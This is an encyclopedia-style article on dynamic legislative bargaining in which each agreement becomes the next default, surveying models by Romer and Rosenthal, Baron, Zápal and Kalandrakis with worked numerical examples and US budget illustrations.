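# Dynamic bargaining with an endogenous status quo

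## How each agreement becomes the default for the next round

Dynamic bargaining with an endogenous status quo, a subject in game theory and political economy, deals with negotiations in which the parties meet repeatedly and their last agreement stays in force until they replace it. The status quo, or default, is the outcome that applies in a round if no new agreement passes. Eraslan, Evdokimov and Zápal (2022), in their survey *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining*, call it endogenous when the previous round of bargaining determines it. An exogenous default comes from outside the bargaining, usually from a law or a constitution. Most of the models describe legislatures, but the same structure occurs elsewhere. Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, list labor contracts, trade treaties and the US central bank's interest rate, which stays the same until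 a committee votes to change it.

The US federal budget contains both kinds of default. Mandatory spending pays for programs such as Social Security (public pensions) and Medicare (health insurance for older people). These programs are typically permanent, so Congress need not decide each year how much to spend on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Distinguishing Between Discretionary and Mandatory Spending* (2025). Discretionary spending pays for most of the work of government departments, including the military. Congress funds it through one-year appropriations acts, and without an act there is no money. In fiscal 2025, the government spent $7.01 trillion, of which $4.17 trillion went to mandatory programs and $1.87 trillion to discretionary programs, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). Interest on the debt made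 up the rest.

The contrast shows when Congress fails to agree. Current appropriations run out on December 11, 2026, and a lapse would be the third of the year (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). During a lapse, Social Security and Medicare payments continue, while agencies stop work that has neither funding nor a legal exception. Air traffic control is one example of work that continues (Seriously Politics, 2026, *Government Shutdown*). Congress will probably avoid a lapse by passing a continuing resolution, a stopgap that holds agencies at their existing funding levels. This is a new temporary agreement rather than an inherited default, because Congress has to pass it and it expires on a set date. If Congress doesn't pass it, the default is still roughly zero. In July 2026, lawmakers were reconsidering the idea of getting rid of shutdowns altogether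 (Heckman, 2026, *Lawmakers look to avoid government shutdown, and reconsider getting rid of them*), which would mean changing the default itself.

Real defaults are more complicated than the single known outcome that the models assume. A mandatory program carries forward eligibility rules and payment formulas rather than a fixed sum of money, so its spending can change. The Congressional Budget Office projects that Social Security spending will grow from $1.58 trillion in 2025 to $2.75 trillion in 2036. Some programs also have features of both mandatory and discretionary spending. Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, counts as mandatory even though its money passes through the annual appropriations bills.

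### The rules of the game

Anesi and Duggan (2016), in *Existence and Indeterminacy of Markovian Equilibria in Dynamic Bargaining Games*, state the majority version in general form. It has three or more parties and an unlimited number of rounds. Each round runs like this:

1. The parties inherit a default, which is the outcome of the round before. (For the very first round, the model simply assumes one.)
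2. Chance picks one party as proposer. Everyone knows the odds.
3. The proposer offers any feasible outcome.
4. All parties vote on the offer at the same time, yes or no.
5. If enough of them vote yes, the offer takes effect. If not, the default applies for this round.
6. Each party receives its payoff from the outcome now in force, and that outcome is the default when the next round opens.

*On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games* (Kalandrakis 2001) studies the best-known special case, in which three legislators divide a new dollar every round. Each has a one-in-three chance of proposing, and a proposal needs two votes to pass. Suppose that last round's division was 50, 30 and 20 cents, and that for now the legislators care only about the current round. Legislator 1 proposes and needs one other vote. Legislator 3's vote is the cheapest, at 20 cents,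 so legislator 1 offers 80, 0 and 20, and the two of them pass it. That division becomes the default for the next round. Legislator 2's vote would have cost 30 cents a round earlier, but it is now the cheapest because legislator 2 gets nothing under the new default. If the rules had instead reset the default to 50, 30 and 20, the first division would not have affected the second.

Anesi and Duggan allow any voting rule under which no party has a veto. Other models give every party a veto, most simply by having two parties who must both agree. Dziuda and Loeper study a minimal version in which two parties choose between two policies, left and right. Each round, a shock changes how much each party likes either policy, and then both vote. The policy changes only if both vote for the change; otherwise the old one stays in force for the round and remains the default in the next. Nobody needs to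 make a proposal, because there is only one alternative to the default. When there are more alternatives, the party that controls the agenda makes an offer, and the other accepts or refuses it. Bowen, Chen and Eraslan's *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (2014), for example, has two parties split a fixed budget each round between a public good and private transfers, and models mandatory spending on the public good as an endogenous status quo.

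The voting rule affects how valuable a default is to the party that prefers it. Under majority rule in a three-member legislature, two members can take away the third's share without her consent. When two parties must both agree, either can keep the inherited outcome in place by rejecting every proposed change.

### One vote, and bargaining that stops at the first deal

Two older models serve as benchmarks because each has a default that the bargaining does not alter. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied a single vote. A public body, such as a school board, wants the largest budget it can get. Only it can propose a budget, which the voters then accept or reject. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level already fixed by law.

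Suppose the median voter's ideal school budget is $10 million and all voters dislike overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is $6 million, the median voter will accept an increase to as much as $14 million, which is as far above the ideal as the fallback is below it, so the board proposes $14 million and gets it. If the fallback is zero, the board can get $20 million, and if it is $9 million, the board can get only $11 million. If the fallback is already $10 million or more, no majority will vote for an increase, so the board can do no better than keep the fallback. The worse the default is for the people who must consent, the more the proposer can take. Romer and Rosenthal proved this relationship for single-peaked preferences in general, meaning that each voter has one favorite level and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction.

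Romer and Rosenthal also considered a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. In their setup, cost-benefit analysis counts the old bridge's value as a cost but leads to the same size of new bridge whatever the old one's condition. If the department controls the agenda, however, voters approve a more expensive bridge when the old one is in worse condition, and if it is bad enough, they approve a sum that every voter would like to see cut. Romer and Rosenthal had a similar concern about zero-base budgeting, a reform then before Congress that would have required programs to be justified from zero every few years. Its supporters wanted to trim waste, but Romer and Rosenthal suspected that for programs nobody would let die, a default of zero would strengthen the agencies, which could threaten Congress with having no program at all. In 1978 they proposed a test in Oregon, where a school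 district's fallback budget depended on what it had spent in 1916, and predicted that districts with a low 1916 base would now be spending more.

The proposer in this model cannot change the default, and the model ends after one vote. If the approved $14 million became next year's fallback, the board could never win voters' approval for more than that, and it would never propose less. A voter who anticipated this would have to judge this year's budget partly as next year's fallback, a consideration that a single-vote model leaves out.

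*Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) allows many rounds, but bargaining ends as soon as a proposal passes. Legislators divide a fixed sum once. If they reject an offer, a proposer is again picked at random, and nobody gets anything until an offer passes. Suppose three legislators are dividing a dollar. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight each gives to the next round relative to this one, so a high δ means patience. All three are in the same position before a proposer is picked, so each expects an average of a third of the dollar from a new round, which is worth δ/3 today. Any legislator will therefore vote for an offer of δ/3. The proposer needs only one other vote, so the best proposal gives δ/3 to one legislator, nothing to the other, and the rest to the proposer. At δ = 0.9 the split is 70, 30 and 0 cents, and it passes at once. *Subgame perfect equilibria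 in majoritarian bargaining* (Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski, 2018) starts from this result.

In this model, the future matters only because legislators compare an offer with what they expect to get if they reject it. Once an offer passes, bargaining ends, so a legislator who got nothing has no later round in which to win a share. It also doesn't matter which offer the legislators rejected, because every rejection returns them to the same starting position.

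### How a party values an outcome

With an inherited default, saying yes has a future too, and a different one for each outcome. The models capture this in one line. For a given party, let u(x) be the payoff from outcome x in the current round. Let v(x) be the continuation value: what the party expects to gain from all later rounds if it carries x into them as the default. The full value of x is then

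U(x) = u(x) + δv(x).

The second term is what the inherited default adds, and it depends on x because x determines which offers can pass next time, and so how much the party can expect to get. In this term, v(x) is the average of U over the possible outcomes of the next round when x is the default, weighted by their probabilities. If a party is sure to get a third of a dollar in every future round whatever the default, v is 1/(3(1 − δ)), or about $3.33 when δ is 0.9.

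Now take a party facing an offer y while the default is s. It votes yes if U(y) is at least as large as U(s), or, after moving the terms around, if

u(s) − u(y) ≤ δ[v(y) − v(s)].

A party accepts an offer if what it gives up today is less than what it gains by starting the next round from a better position. Suppose the default pays a legislator 30 cents and has a continuation value of $3.00, while the offer pays 20 cents and has a continuation value of $3.20. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, she loses 10 cents now and gains 18 cents in discounted future value, so she votes for the offer. Accepting a worse outcome today to carry a better default into the next round is called strategic positioning. A party can also reject an offer that it would enjoy today because the offer would make a bad default for the next round.

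The same inequality shows why the kind of default matters in the budget example. If the law resets the default to zero each year, next year's starting point is the same whatever Congress does now, so v(y) equals v(s) and the right-hand side is zero. This assumes that nothing else, such as accumulated debt, links the years. The party then compares only today's payoffs, as Romer and Rosenthal's voters do. Setting δ to zero has the same effect, since parties that place no value on the future don't care what default they leave.

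Continuation values depend on how everyone will behave later, and that behavior depends in turn on the continuation values. Most of the literature handles this circularity by using a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each party's strategy depends only on the current state, here the default. The strategies must be best replies to one another from every possible default, including those that are never reached in play. A division of 50, 30 and 20 cents must therefore lead to the same offers and votes whether the parties reached it by compromise or by a double-cross. This rules out grudges and promises such as "I will treat you fairly as long as you do the same". That is a strong assumption about people who meet year after year, but it keeps the problem manageable and isolates the effect of the default from the effects of reputation and revenge.

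Even so, the equilibria are hard to find. Anesi and Duggan point out that the standard existence theorems for games of this type do not apply, because they require a kind of continuity that this game lacks. One way to solve this problem is to add random noise to the default and to the parties' preferences. Theorists have mostly constructed equilibria directly instead. Kalandrakis, for example, starts with an informed guess about the pattern of play, works out the continuation values it implies, and then checks that no legislator could do better by departing from it. Often the guess concerns an absorbing set, a set of outcomes that bargaining never leaves once it is there. A successful check proves that the pattern is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one.

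The models also assume that each party votes as if its own vote decided the matter. Without this assumption, almost any outcome is possible. Suppose the default gives three legislators a third of the dollar each, and one of them proposes to take it all. If all three vote yes, neither of the losers can stop the proposal by switching, because two yes votes remain. Voting yes is therefore a best reply for each of them, and the proposal passes unanimously. In the two-party game, if each party expects the other to vote for the old policy, neither can change the outcome by voting differently, so they could keep forever a policy that both would like to drop. Theorists exclude such cases by requiring that nobody use a voting strategy that is never better than another and sometimes worse. A party then votes yes exactly when U(y) is at least U(s), with ties going to the proposer. This matters for models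 that predict deadlock, since otherwise the deadlock might occur only because each party expects the other to vote no.

Models built on these rules predict very different outcomes. In a 1996 model by the political economist David Baron, policy moves to the median voter's position. Kalandrakis's dollar game ends in a rotating dictatorship, in which each round's proposer takes the whole dollar. Some researchers, beginning with Dennis Epple and Michael Riordan (1987), have argued that a fair division can last. Dziuda and Loeper predict that patient parties may end up in gridlock, keeping a default that all of them would currently prefer to change. It can also be argued that the inherited default protects the weaker party.

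## The case that agreements move toward the middle

When legislators with single-peaked preferences disagree about one quantity, such as how generous a public pension should be, the median legislator is the one whose ideal level falls in the middle. Baron (1996), in *A Dynamic Theory of Collective Goods Programs*, studied this situation under majority rule, with the last program enacted as the default. He concluded that the program can expand or contract for a time but eventually reaches the median legislator's ideal point and stays there. His model assumes an odd number of legislators who are equally patient and equally likely to propose.

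Part of the argument holds even if legislators don't look ahead. As with Romer and Rosenthal's school budget, if every legislator equally dislikes policies that are the same distance from their ideal on either side, a proposal passes only if it is no further from the median than the default is. With the median at 0 and the default at 0.8, only policies from −0.8 to 0.8 can pass, so policy can cross to the other side but can't move further from the median. Eventually the median legislator gets to propose. She proposes 0, a majority accepts, and no later proposal can defeat it, so the median is an absorbing set with a single member.

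Policy can take a long time to reach the median. Zápal (2014), in *Simple Markovian Equilibria in Dynamic Spatial Legislative Bargaining*, calculates the average wait as one divided by the median legislator's chance of proposing. With three equally likely proposers, the average is three rounds, and there is a 13 percent chance that policy is still away from the median after five. With 101 equally likely proposers, it is 101 rounds, or about a century for an annual budget. Whether agreements are moderate within a realistic period therefore depends on what the other legislators propose in the meantime.

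### Giving up ground to limit the next proposer

Baron starts from what he calls the durability problem, that a future legislature can undo whatever the present one does. A right-wing proposer who wins an extreme policy today also makes it the default for later bargaining, and the median legislator will accept a large swing to the left to get away from it. Strategic positioning means choosing a more moderate policy, which leaves her less eager for change and so limits how far the left can go.

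This constructed example of a two-round game does not come from Baron's article. Three parties have ideal points −1, 0 and 1. In each round, a party's payoff is minus the square of the distance between the policy and its ideal point, and each party proposes with probability 1/3. The initial default is 0.8, and the discount factor δ is 0.9.

Start with the second round. No future remains, so each proposer picks its favorite among the policies that the median party will accept. If the default is x, somewhere between 0 and 1, the left proposes −x, the median party 0 and the right x. The right's average payoff in that round is

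−[(1 + x)² + 1 + (1 − x)²]/3 = −(1 + 2x²/3).

Now go back to the first round and let the right propose. It could keep 0.8, which is as close to its ideal as the median party will let it get. If it offers x instead, its total payoff is

−(1 − x)² − δ(1 + 2x²/3),

which is highest at x = 3/(3 + 2δ), or 0.625. The median party accepts, because 0.625 is better for it today and means smaller swings tomorrow.

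| The right's payoff | Keep 0.8 | Offer 0.625 |
|---|---|---|
| First round | −0.040 | −0.141 |
| Second round, if the left proposes | −3.240 | −2.641 |
| Second round, if the median party proposes | −1.000 | −1.000 |
| Second round, if the right proposes | −0.040 | −0.141 |
| Second-round average | −1.427 | −1.260 |
| Total, with the second round weighted by 0.9 | −1.324 | −1.275 |

The right gives up about 0.10 today and gains about 0.15 in discounted future value. All of the gain comes from the case in which the left proposes next. The gain depends on squared losses, which make a distant policy hurt much more than a nearby one. If losses grew in proportion to distance, the right's average second-round payoff would be −1 whatever default it left, and it would keep policy at 0.8. Moderation in this example is insurance that benefits only a party that particularly dislikes large swings. The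 protection is partial, since a left-wing proposer still moves policy to −0.625, and only the median policy is fully durable.

In a recent variant, proposers can insure themselves through moderation without giving up any payoff in the current round. Gersbach and Valkanova (2024), in *Voting with Random Proposers*, analyze a procedure with a fixed number of rounds in which each round's winner becomes the next default but only the last winner takes effect, so proposers in earlier rounds gain nothing immediately from an extreme policy. They show that, under certain assumptions about how opinion is spread, these proposers do best by offering the median policy, unless their own ideal is at the far end of a lopsided distribution. When opinion is roughly balanced, two rounds are enough to reach the median. The constructed example gives the same answer if the first-round payoff is removed, because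 the right's average second-round payoff is highest at x = 0. In legislatures with inherited defaults, however, each agreement takes effect until it is replaced, so a proposer who moderates gives up some payoff in the current round.

### When there is no last round

The two-round example is easy to solve because legislators in the second round have no later round to consider. Without a last round, each vote is a choice between two uncertain futures, and it isn't obvious that the median legislator still decides the outcome. Zápal proves that she does if losses are quadratic, because the difference in value between two futures is then linear in a legislator's ideal point. If the median legislator prefers one future, so does everyone on at least one side of her, and together they form a majority. This can fail with other kinds of losses. Baron's model allowed a more general form, and Zápal describes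 Baron's results as a partial characterization of the equilibrium.

A worse difficulty is that a party's ranking of possible defaults may no longer have a single peak. Zápal gives an example with the same spacing, odds and patience as the one above but no last round. Suppose both wings planned never to propose anything further than 0.4 from the median. Then every default from 0.4 outward would lead to the same offers of −0.4, 0 or 0.4 next round. A right-wing proposer facing a distant default could get its ideal point, 1, without changing next round's offers, so it would break the plan.

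In equilibrium only one wing moderates. If the right proposes 1 whenever it can, the left benefits from stopping at −0.4, since that default limits the right to 0.4 next time. Once the left does so, the right could restrain it further only by proposing something closer to the median than 0.4, which would give up too much. Under Zápal's strategies, starting from a distant default, the right's payoff over the whole game is about −9.09 when it proposes 1, and the left's is about −9.60 when it proposes −0.4. If the left proposed −1 for one round instead, its payoff would fall to about −10.11. In a mirror-image equilibrium the right moderates, and each wing prefers the equilibrium in which the other moderates. Zápal calls moderation a strategic substitute. He adds that an example presented in Baron's article as a complete equilibrium cannot be one, because in equilibria of this type no two legislators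 can moderate to the same distance from the median.

Zápal's method for finding these equilibria rests on what he calls a strategic bliss point. This is the policy that a legislator proposes when the default is distant enough to give her a free choice. (Her ordinary bliss point is her ideal policy.) If the default is closer to the median than that, she proposes a policy on her own side at the same distance as the default. An algorithm supplies the strategic bliss points:

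1. Set the median legislator's strategic bliss point at the median, and put everyone else on a list.
2. For each legislator on the list, compute a candidate at distance d(1 − 2δr) from the median, on her own side. Here d is the distance of her ideal point from the median, and r is the combined chance of proposing of the people on the list who are on the opposite side. If 2δr is 1 or more, the candidate is the median itself.
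3. Make the candidate closest to the median final, and take that legislator off the list. If there is a tie, choose either one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

In the three-party example, both wings start with a candidate at distance 1 − 2(0.9)(1/3) = 0.4 from the median. If the left's candidate becomes final, the right has no opponent remaining on the list, so r is zero and the right's strategic bliss point is its ideal, 1. Moderation increases with patience and with the opponents' chance of proposing. In another of Zápal's examples, five legislators have ideal points 1 to 5 and δ is again 0.9. The two on the left each propose 40 percent of the time, and the two on the right each propose 5 percent of the time. Both right-wing legislators then propose what the median legislator would, while the left-wing legislators don't moderate at all.

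The algorithm produces only candidates for an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each legislator's strategy must be her best choice from every default, but she might do better by jumping past her strategic bliss point toward her ideal, into a range where her opponents no longer respond to the default. Zápal gives two conditions that rule this out, each of which can be tested by checking a finite number of policies. Condition S is sufficient and requires that her total value never rise between her strategic bliss point and her ideal point. Condition N is necessary and sufficient, and requires only that no policy in that range be better for her than her strategic bliss point.

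Zápal (2016) proves in *Markovian equilibria in dynamic spatial legislative bargaining* that with three parties, an equilibrium exists for any ideal points, any proposal probabilities and any discount factor, and that policy converges to the median, although some cases need a small adjustment to the strategies. With seven evenly spaced, equally likely proposers, there are eight equilibria in simple strategies when the discount factor is 0.5, none when it is 0.9 and two when it is 0.95. The absence of one at 0.9 doesn't rule out an equilibrium in more complicated strategies. The eight equilibria at 0.5 differ in which proposers moderate, but from any given default, the average distance between the next policy and the median is the same in all of them.

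Patient members can also bring policy close to the median without the hundred-year wait for the median legislator's turn to propose. In a large legislature of evenly spaced and very patient members, Zápal finds that everyone on one side of the median moderates almost all the way, while nobody on the other side moderates at all. A single proposal from the moderating side brings policy close to the median, and policy can't move away again. Such a proposal should come within about two rounds on average.

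The median party may get to propose less often than equal odds suggest. In *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Endogenous Proposers* (Fong and Deng, 2011), three parties compete for the right to propose in an all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids. The median party never actively competes. If it seldom proposed and the wings shared the remaining chances equally, Zápal's formula would put the moderate wing's strategic bliss point at about 1 − δ, or 0.1 when δ is 0.9. Policy would then get near the middle quickly, even if it took a long time to reach the middle itself. However, Zápal's formula treats the odds of proposing as fixed, while in Fong and Deng's model they depend on the parties' bids.

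An agreement near the middle may still be inefficient, even when parties bargain by majority rule over one issue with a clear median and an inherited default. In *Pareto efficiency in the dynamic one-dimensional bargaining model*, Kalandrakis (2014) constructs an equilibrium in which, from a range of defaults, the parties may agree on a Pareto-dominated policy, meaning that another policy would be better for at least one party and worse for none. The equilibrium is symmetric, so it doesn't require one wing to moderate while the other holds out. But each party's total value has a flat top, a range of policies that it ranks equally once it takes the future into account. Kalandrakis also proves that no symmetric equilibrium exists in which each party has a single peak instead.

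### More than one issue

When legislators bargain over two issues together, such as the size of a program and who pays for it, there is usually no median position. If three legislators' ideal points form a triangle, then for any policy there is another that two of them prefer. Baron and Herron (2003), in *A dynamic model of multidimensional collective choice*, studied this case with three legislators and a fixed number of rounds. Kalandrakis, citing an earlier version of their work, reports that the problem was too irregular to solve with algebra, so they computed solutions numerically. Policies tended to be more central when the legislators were more patient and when more rounds remained. Strategic positioning would predict this pattern, but the evidence comes from computed cases with a known final round, and Kalandrakis treats the claim that it extends to the infinite game as a conjecture.

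Kalandrakis also cites a 1984 study by Ferejohn, McKelvey and Packel. In its model, short-sighted committee members vote on alternatives drawn at random from those that a majority prefers to the default. Policy never settles, but it is in a central region most of the time. Some of the pull toward the center may therefore come from majority voting itself, as it does when policies lie on a line.

Zápal gets exact results in several dimensions by assuming that the ideal points balance. Each legislator has a counterpart directly across from her, with the median legislator's ideal point on the line between them. How strongly she moderates then depends on the angles between ideal points. An opponent directly opposite counts twice as much as one at a right angle, and someone in the same direction doesn't count at all. Suppose one legislator is at the center and four others are at equal distances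 north, south, east and west, all five are equally likely to propose, and δ is 0.9. In one solution, the outer four propose policies 28, 46, 82 and 100 percent of the way from the center to their ideal points. Moving a single ideal point off its line breaks the balance. *Dynamic Legislative Policy Making* (Duggan and Kalandrakis 2012) adds small random shocks to preferences and to the default, and gives conditions under which long-run policy stays close to the core, the set of policies that no majority wants to replace, though this still requires that at least one such policy exists.

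When legislators divide money, a majority can outvote any division. If three legislators share a dollar equally, any two of them can vote for 50 cents each and nothing for the third, and a different majority can then overturn that division. When policies lie on a line, a right-wing proposer who moderates is relying on the median legislator to refuse a larger swing to the left. No legislator in the dollar game has a fixed position in the middle, so a proposer can't rely on anyone in this way. Kalandrakis's dollar game otherwise follows the same procedure as Baron's model, but it ends in a rotating dictatorship, however patient the legislators are.

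## The case that the current proposer takes everything

Kalandrakis (2004), in *A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game*, constructs a Markov perfect equilibrium of the dollar game for any discount factor. In this equilibrium, every starting division leads to a rotating dictatorship, usually within a few rounds. The three legislators care only about their own money and are risk-neutral, meaning they value every extra cent equally.

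An unequal default lets the next proposer buy votes for little money. A legislator who got nothing last round loses no money today by voting for a change, so a proposer can get her vote without paying her. A proposer needs only one vote besides her own and has no reason to pay both of the others, so she leaves one of them with nothing. Whoever proposes next can then get that legislator's vote for free.

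Kalandrakis guesses that play ends up at divisions that leave two legislators with nothing. He works back from there to divisions that leave one legislator with nothing, and then to divisions that give every legislator something.

### Working back from two zeros

Suppose the default is (1, 0, 0), so that legislator 1 has the whole dollar. Legislator 2 now proposes to take it all. Legislator 3 gets nothing this round however she votes, and if every later proposer is going to take everything anyway, her future is the same too. She is indifferent, ties go to the proposer, and the proposal passes over legislator 1's objection. Legislator 3 could do the same with legislator 2's vote, and legislator 1 can simply keep what she has. Each of them therefore expects a third of a dollar in every later round, which gives a continuation value of

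V = 1/(3(1 − δ)),

or about 3.333 when δ is 0.9. Not much depends on the rule for ties. If indifferent legislators voted no, a fraction of a cent would be enough to change legislator 3's mind.

Now let the default be (a, b, 0), with a at least as large as b. Legislators 1 and 2 can each take the whole dollar with legislator 3's vote, for a reason that the numbers below make clear. Legislator 3 has no free vote available and must buy one. Unless a and b are close together, legislator 2's vote is the cheaper. Legislator 3 offers b to legislator 2, keeps a for herself and leaves legislator 1 with nothing. The next default is then (0, b, a), in which legislator 2 is exactly where she was and the other two have swapped places. The continuation values must satisfy three equations, in which the terms on the right cover proposals by legislators 1, 2 and 3 in turn:

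v₁ = ⅓(1 + δV) + ⅓δV + ⅓δv₃

v₂ = ⅓δV + ⅓(1 + δV) + ⅓(b + δv₂)

v₃ = ⅓δV + ⅓δV + ⅓(a + δv₁)

Kalandrakis solves them to get

v₁ = V − δb/(9 − δ²)

v₂ = V + b/(3 − δ)

v₃ = V − 3b/(9 − δ²).

Take the default (0.70, 0.30, 0) and a discount factor of 0.9. The continuation values are about 3.300 for legislator 1, 3.476 for legislator 2 and 3.223 for legislator 3, against 3.333 for everyone under rotation. Adding this round's money to 0.9 times the continuation value gives the full value of each outcome:

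| Outcome this round | Legislator 1 | Legislator 2 | Legislator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The default stays, (0.70, 0.30, 0) | 3.670 | 3.429 | 2.901 |
| Legislator 1 takes everything | 4.000 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| Legislator 2 takes everything | 3.000 | 4.000 | 3.000 |
| Legislator 3's offer passes, (0, 0.30, 0.70) | 2.901 | 3.429 | 3.670 |

Legislator 3 votes to give legislator 1 the whole dollar. She gets nothing today either way, but her discounted future payoff is 0.9 × 3.333 = 3.000 if the proposal passes and 0.9 × 3.223 = 2.901 if it fails. The difference of about 10 cents comes mostly from what she would have to pay as the next proposer. If the default stays at (0.70, 0.30, 0), she must give 30 cents to legislator 2, but if legislator 1 has taken everything, she can get legislator 2's vote for nothing. She has a one-in-three chance of proposing, so that saving is worth 10 cents on average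 before discounting. She therefore strictly prefers the more unequal division, whereas the excluded legislator is indifferent when two legislators already have nothing.

Legislator 2 has the highest continuation value, although legislator 1's share is more than twice hers. Legislator 3 would choose to buy legislator 2's vote because she has only 30 cents, while legislator 1's vote would cost 70 cents.

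### Why proposers sometimes randomize

When the two positive shares are close, being the likely partner matters more than the difference in money. Suppose the default is (0.55, 0.45, 0), again with δ at 0.9. If everyone expected legislator 3 to buy legislator 2's vote, the default would be worth 3.643 to legislator 2 and only 3.505 to legislator 1. Legislator 1 has 10 cents more today, but she would expect to be left out whenever legislator 3 proposed, so she would settle for about 35 cents. That is less than legislator 2's 45 cents, so legislator 3 would prefer to buy her vote instead. But if everyone expected legislator 3 to buy legislator 1's vote, legislator 2 would become the cheaper partner.

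Neither fixed choice can be part of the equilibrium, so legislator 3 randomizes. She offers 45 cents to legislator 1 about 26 percent of the time and to legislator 2 the rest. At those odds the default is worth 3.565 to each of them, so she has no reason to prefer either partner. With this discount factor, randomizing begins once the smaller share exceeds about 40 cents, and at an even split the odds are 50–50. Randomizing prevents either partner from demanding a larger offer because she is guaranteed a place in the majority.

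### Defaults that give everyone something

A default that gives every player a positive share can occur only at the start, because no proposer in this equilibrium pays two partners. Kalandrakis needs eight cases for the algebra, but there are two basic patterns.

If one legislator's share is small enough, she votes to give it up. For example, when the default is (0.65, 0.30, 0.05), legislator 3's continuation value from keeping it is the same 3.223 as before, because she would again have to pay 30 cents to legislator 2 if she proposed next. Keeping the default is worth 0.05 + 2.901 = 2.951 to her, while letting legislator 1 or 2 take everything is worth 3.000. She gives up 5 cents today to gain about 10 in discounted future value. This is strategic positioning, but it pushes the division toward an extreme. With legislator 2 at 30 cents, legislator 3 would give up as much as 9.9 cents.

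Otherwise, the proposer pays one partner and leaves the other with nothing. From an equal default, the partner accepts (3 − δ)/9 of the dollar, or 23.3 cents when δ is 0.9, and the proposer keeps 76.7 cents. This is 10 cents less than the partner's default third, but accepting makes her the legislator whose vote the excluded legislator would have to buy next round. That raises her continuation value from 3.333 to 3.444, a gain also worth 10 cents after discounting, so she is just willing to accept.

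The equal division therefore lasts no longer than the first vote, and what follows it is quick:

| Default | Chance that the next division has two zeros | Chance that it has one zero |
|---|---|---|
| Two zeros | 1 | 0 |
| One zero | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| No zeros, smallest share low enough to surrender | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| No zeros, all other cases | 0 | 1 |

The 2/3 is the chance that the proposer is one of the two legislators who can take everything. From a division with one zero, rotating dictatorship therefore begins after an average of 1.5 rounds. The slowest starting points need one more round to produce the first zero, so the maximum expected time is 2.5 rounds. Starting from equal shares, the chance that no proposer has yet taken everything is one in three after two rounds and about 1 percent after five. Divisions with two zeros are an absorbing set: once one legislator has everything, every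 later division also gives everything to one legislator, the current proposer. The same legislator proposes again with a one-in-three chance in each later round, and the division then stays the same.

### Why the future doesn't restrain the proposer

A proposer who takes everything knows that she will probably lose it next round. A similar fear can lead a proposer to moderate when policies lie on a line, but in the dollar game moderation gains her too little. When δ is 0.9, a division that pays only two legislators can raise her discounted future value by at most about 17 cents compared with taking everything. To get that increase, she must take the smaller of the two shares, about 40 cents, and so give up 60 cents today. The amount she takes also doesn't affect what her opponents gain when she loses the dollar, because under rotation the next proposer takes the whole dollar whoever had it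 before.

Patience makes extreme outcomes easier to reach. Kalandrakis points out that the long-run pattern is the same as if legislators placed no weight on the future, but patient legislators accept less for their votes on the way there. If δ were zero, a partner would want 33.3 cents instead of 23.3 to break up an equal division. The legislator with 5 cents in the example above would insist on 5 cents, because she would place no value on a free vote next round.

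This result does more damage to the idea that majorities find the center than the endless cycling that worried earlier theorists. Majority rule over money does cycle, but only three divisions occur in the long run, and they are the most unequal ones available. If legislators voted only on this round's money, none of the three could defeat any other division, since at most one legislator would gain. They pass because of ties and because excluded legislators want cheap votes later. They also lie outside the uncovered set, a group of outcomes that theorists had proposed as a general prediction for majority voting.

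The proposer can take everything because each round's default is the previous round's division. If the law reset the default to equal thirds each round, a proposer would always have to pay 33.3 cents for a vote and could never keep more than 66.7. Kalandrakis suggests that this kind of problem may help explain why legislatures often settle budgets against a fixed default, frequently zero, while letting other laws continue. But a zero default helps only under some procedures. If rejection left every legislator with nothing for the year, a proposer could still take the whole dollar. In Baron and Ferejohn's model, the proposer has to give a partner a share because a rejected offer leads to another round of bargaining over the same money.

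### Larger legislatures and unequal chances

Kalandrakis (2009), in *Minimum winning coalitions and endogenous status quo*, extends the result to any odd number of legislators from five upward. In these larger legislatures, a proposer has taken everything by the third round at the latest. With three legislators, no fixed number of rounds guarantees this, because the excluded legislator may propose several times in a row and has to give someone else a share each time.

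In a legislature of five, a proposal needs three votes. The first proposer pays at most two others, so at least two legislators end the round with nothing. If one of them proposes next, the other will vote for her proposal without being paid. She then has to pay only one more legislator, which leaves three with nothing. From then on, every proposer, including one who has nothing herself, can find two others who will vote for her proposal without being paid.

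The price of a vote can also exceed what the legislator would get under the default. Suppose the default gives five equally likely proposers 0, 0, 10, 12 and 78 cents, δ is 0.9, and one of the two legislators with nothing is proposing. If she were certain to approach the legislator with 10 cents, that legislator would ask for 15.6. By refusing, the legislator would keep her 10 cents and have a two-in-five chance that the next proposer needs to buy her vote. Once she accepts, votes are free, and she is paid again only if she proposes. The legislator with 12 cents, expecting no offer, would accept 12, so the proposer again has to randomize. She offers 13.4 cents to the legislator with 10 cents about 71 percent of the time and to the one with 12 cents about 29 percent of the time.

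The result also holds when legislators have unequal chances of proposing, provided that they are risk-neutral. Each legislator's long-run average share equals her chance of proposing, so one who proposes 40 percent of the time averages 40 cents a round. Whoever sets those chances can therefore produce any average division of the dollar. If only one legislator can propose, she takes the whole dollar from the second round on, even though the voters look ahead.

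A legislator who proposes next round can take the whole dollar under either the default or the offer, so her own chance of proposing does not affect how she compares the two. In bargaining that stops at the first deal, by contrast, frequent proposers demand more for their votes because a refusal preserves their chance to propose. Kalandrakis (2007), in *Majority Rule Dynamics with Endogenous Status Quo*, an earlier version of the work, reports that winning majorities may even include legislators with high chances of proposing over those with low chances, other things being equal.

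The extension is much less general about attitudes to risk. If legislators are risk-averse, the theorem applies only if they are equally likely to propose and their risk aversion is very mild. With the utility of a full dollar set at 1, the utility of any share x can be no more than (1 + ε)x for some small ε, and one step of the proof uses an ε no higher than 1/142. Square-root utility, a common textbook case, is far outside this limit because it gives one cent a utility of 0.1, ten times its utility under linear preferences. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the theorem doesn't show that rotation fails whenever ε is larger. But Kalandrakis finds that the equilibrium breaks down once risk aversion is strong enough.

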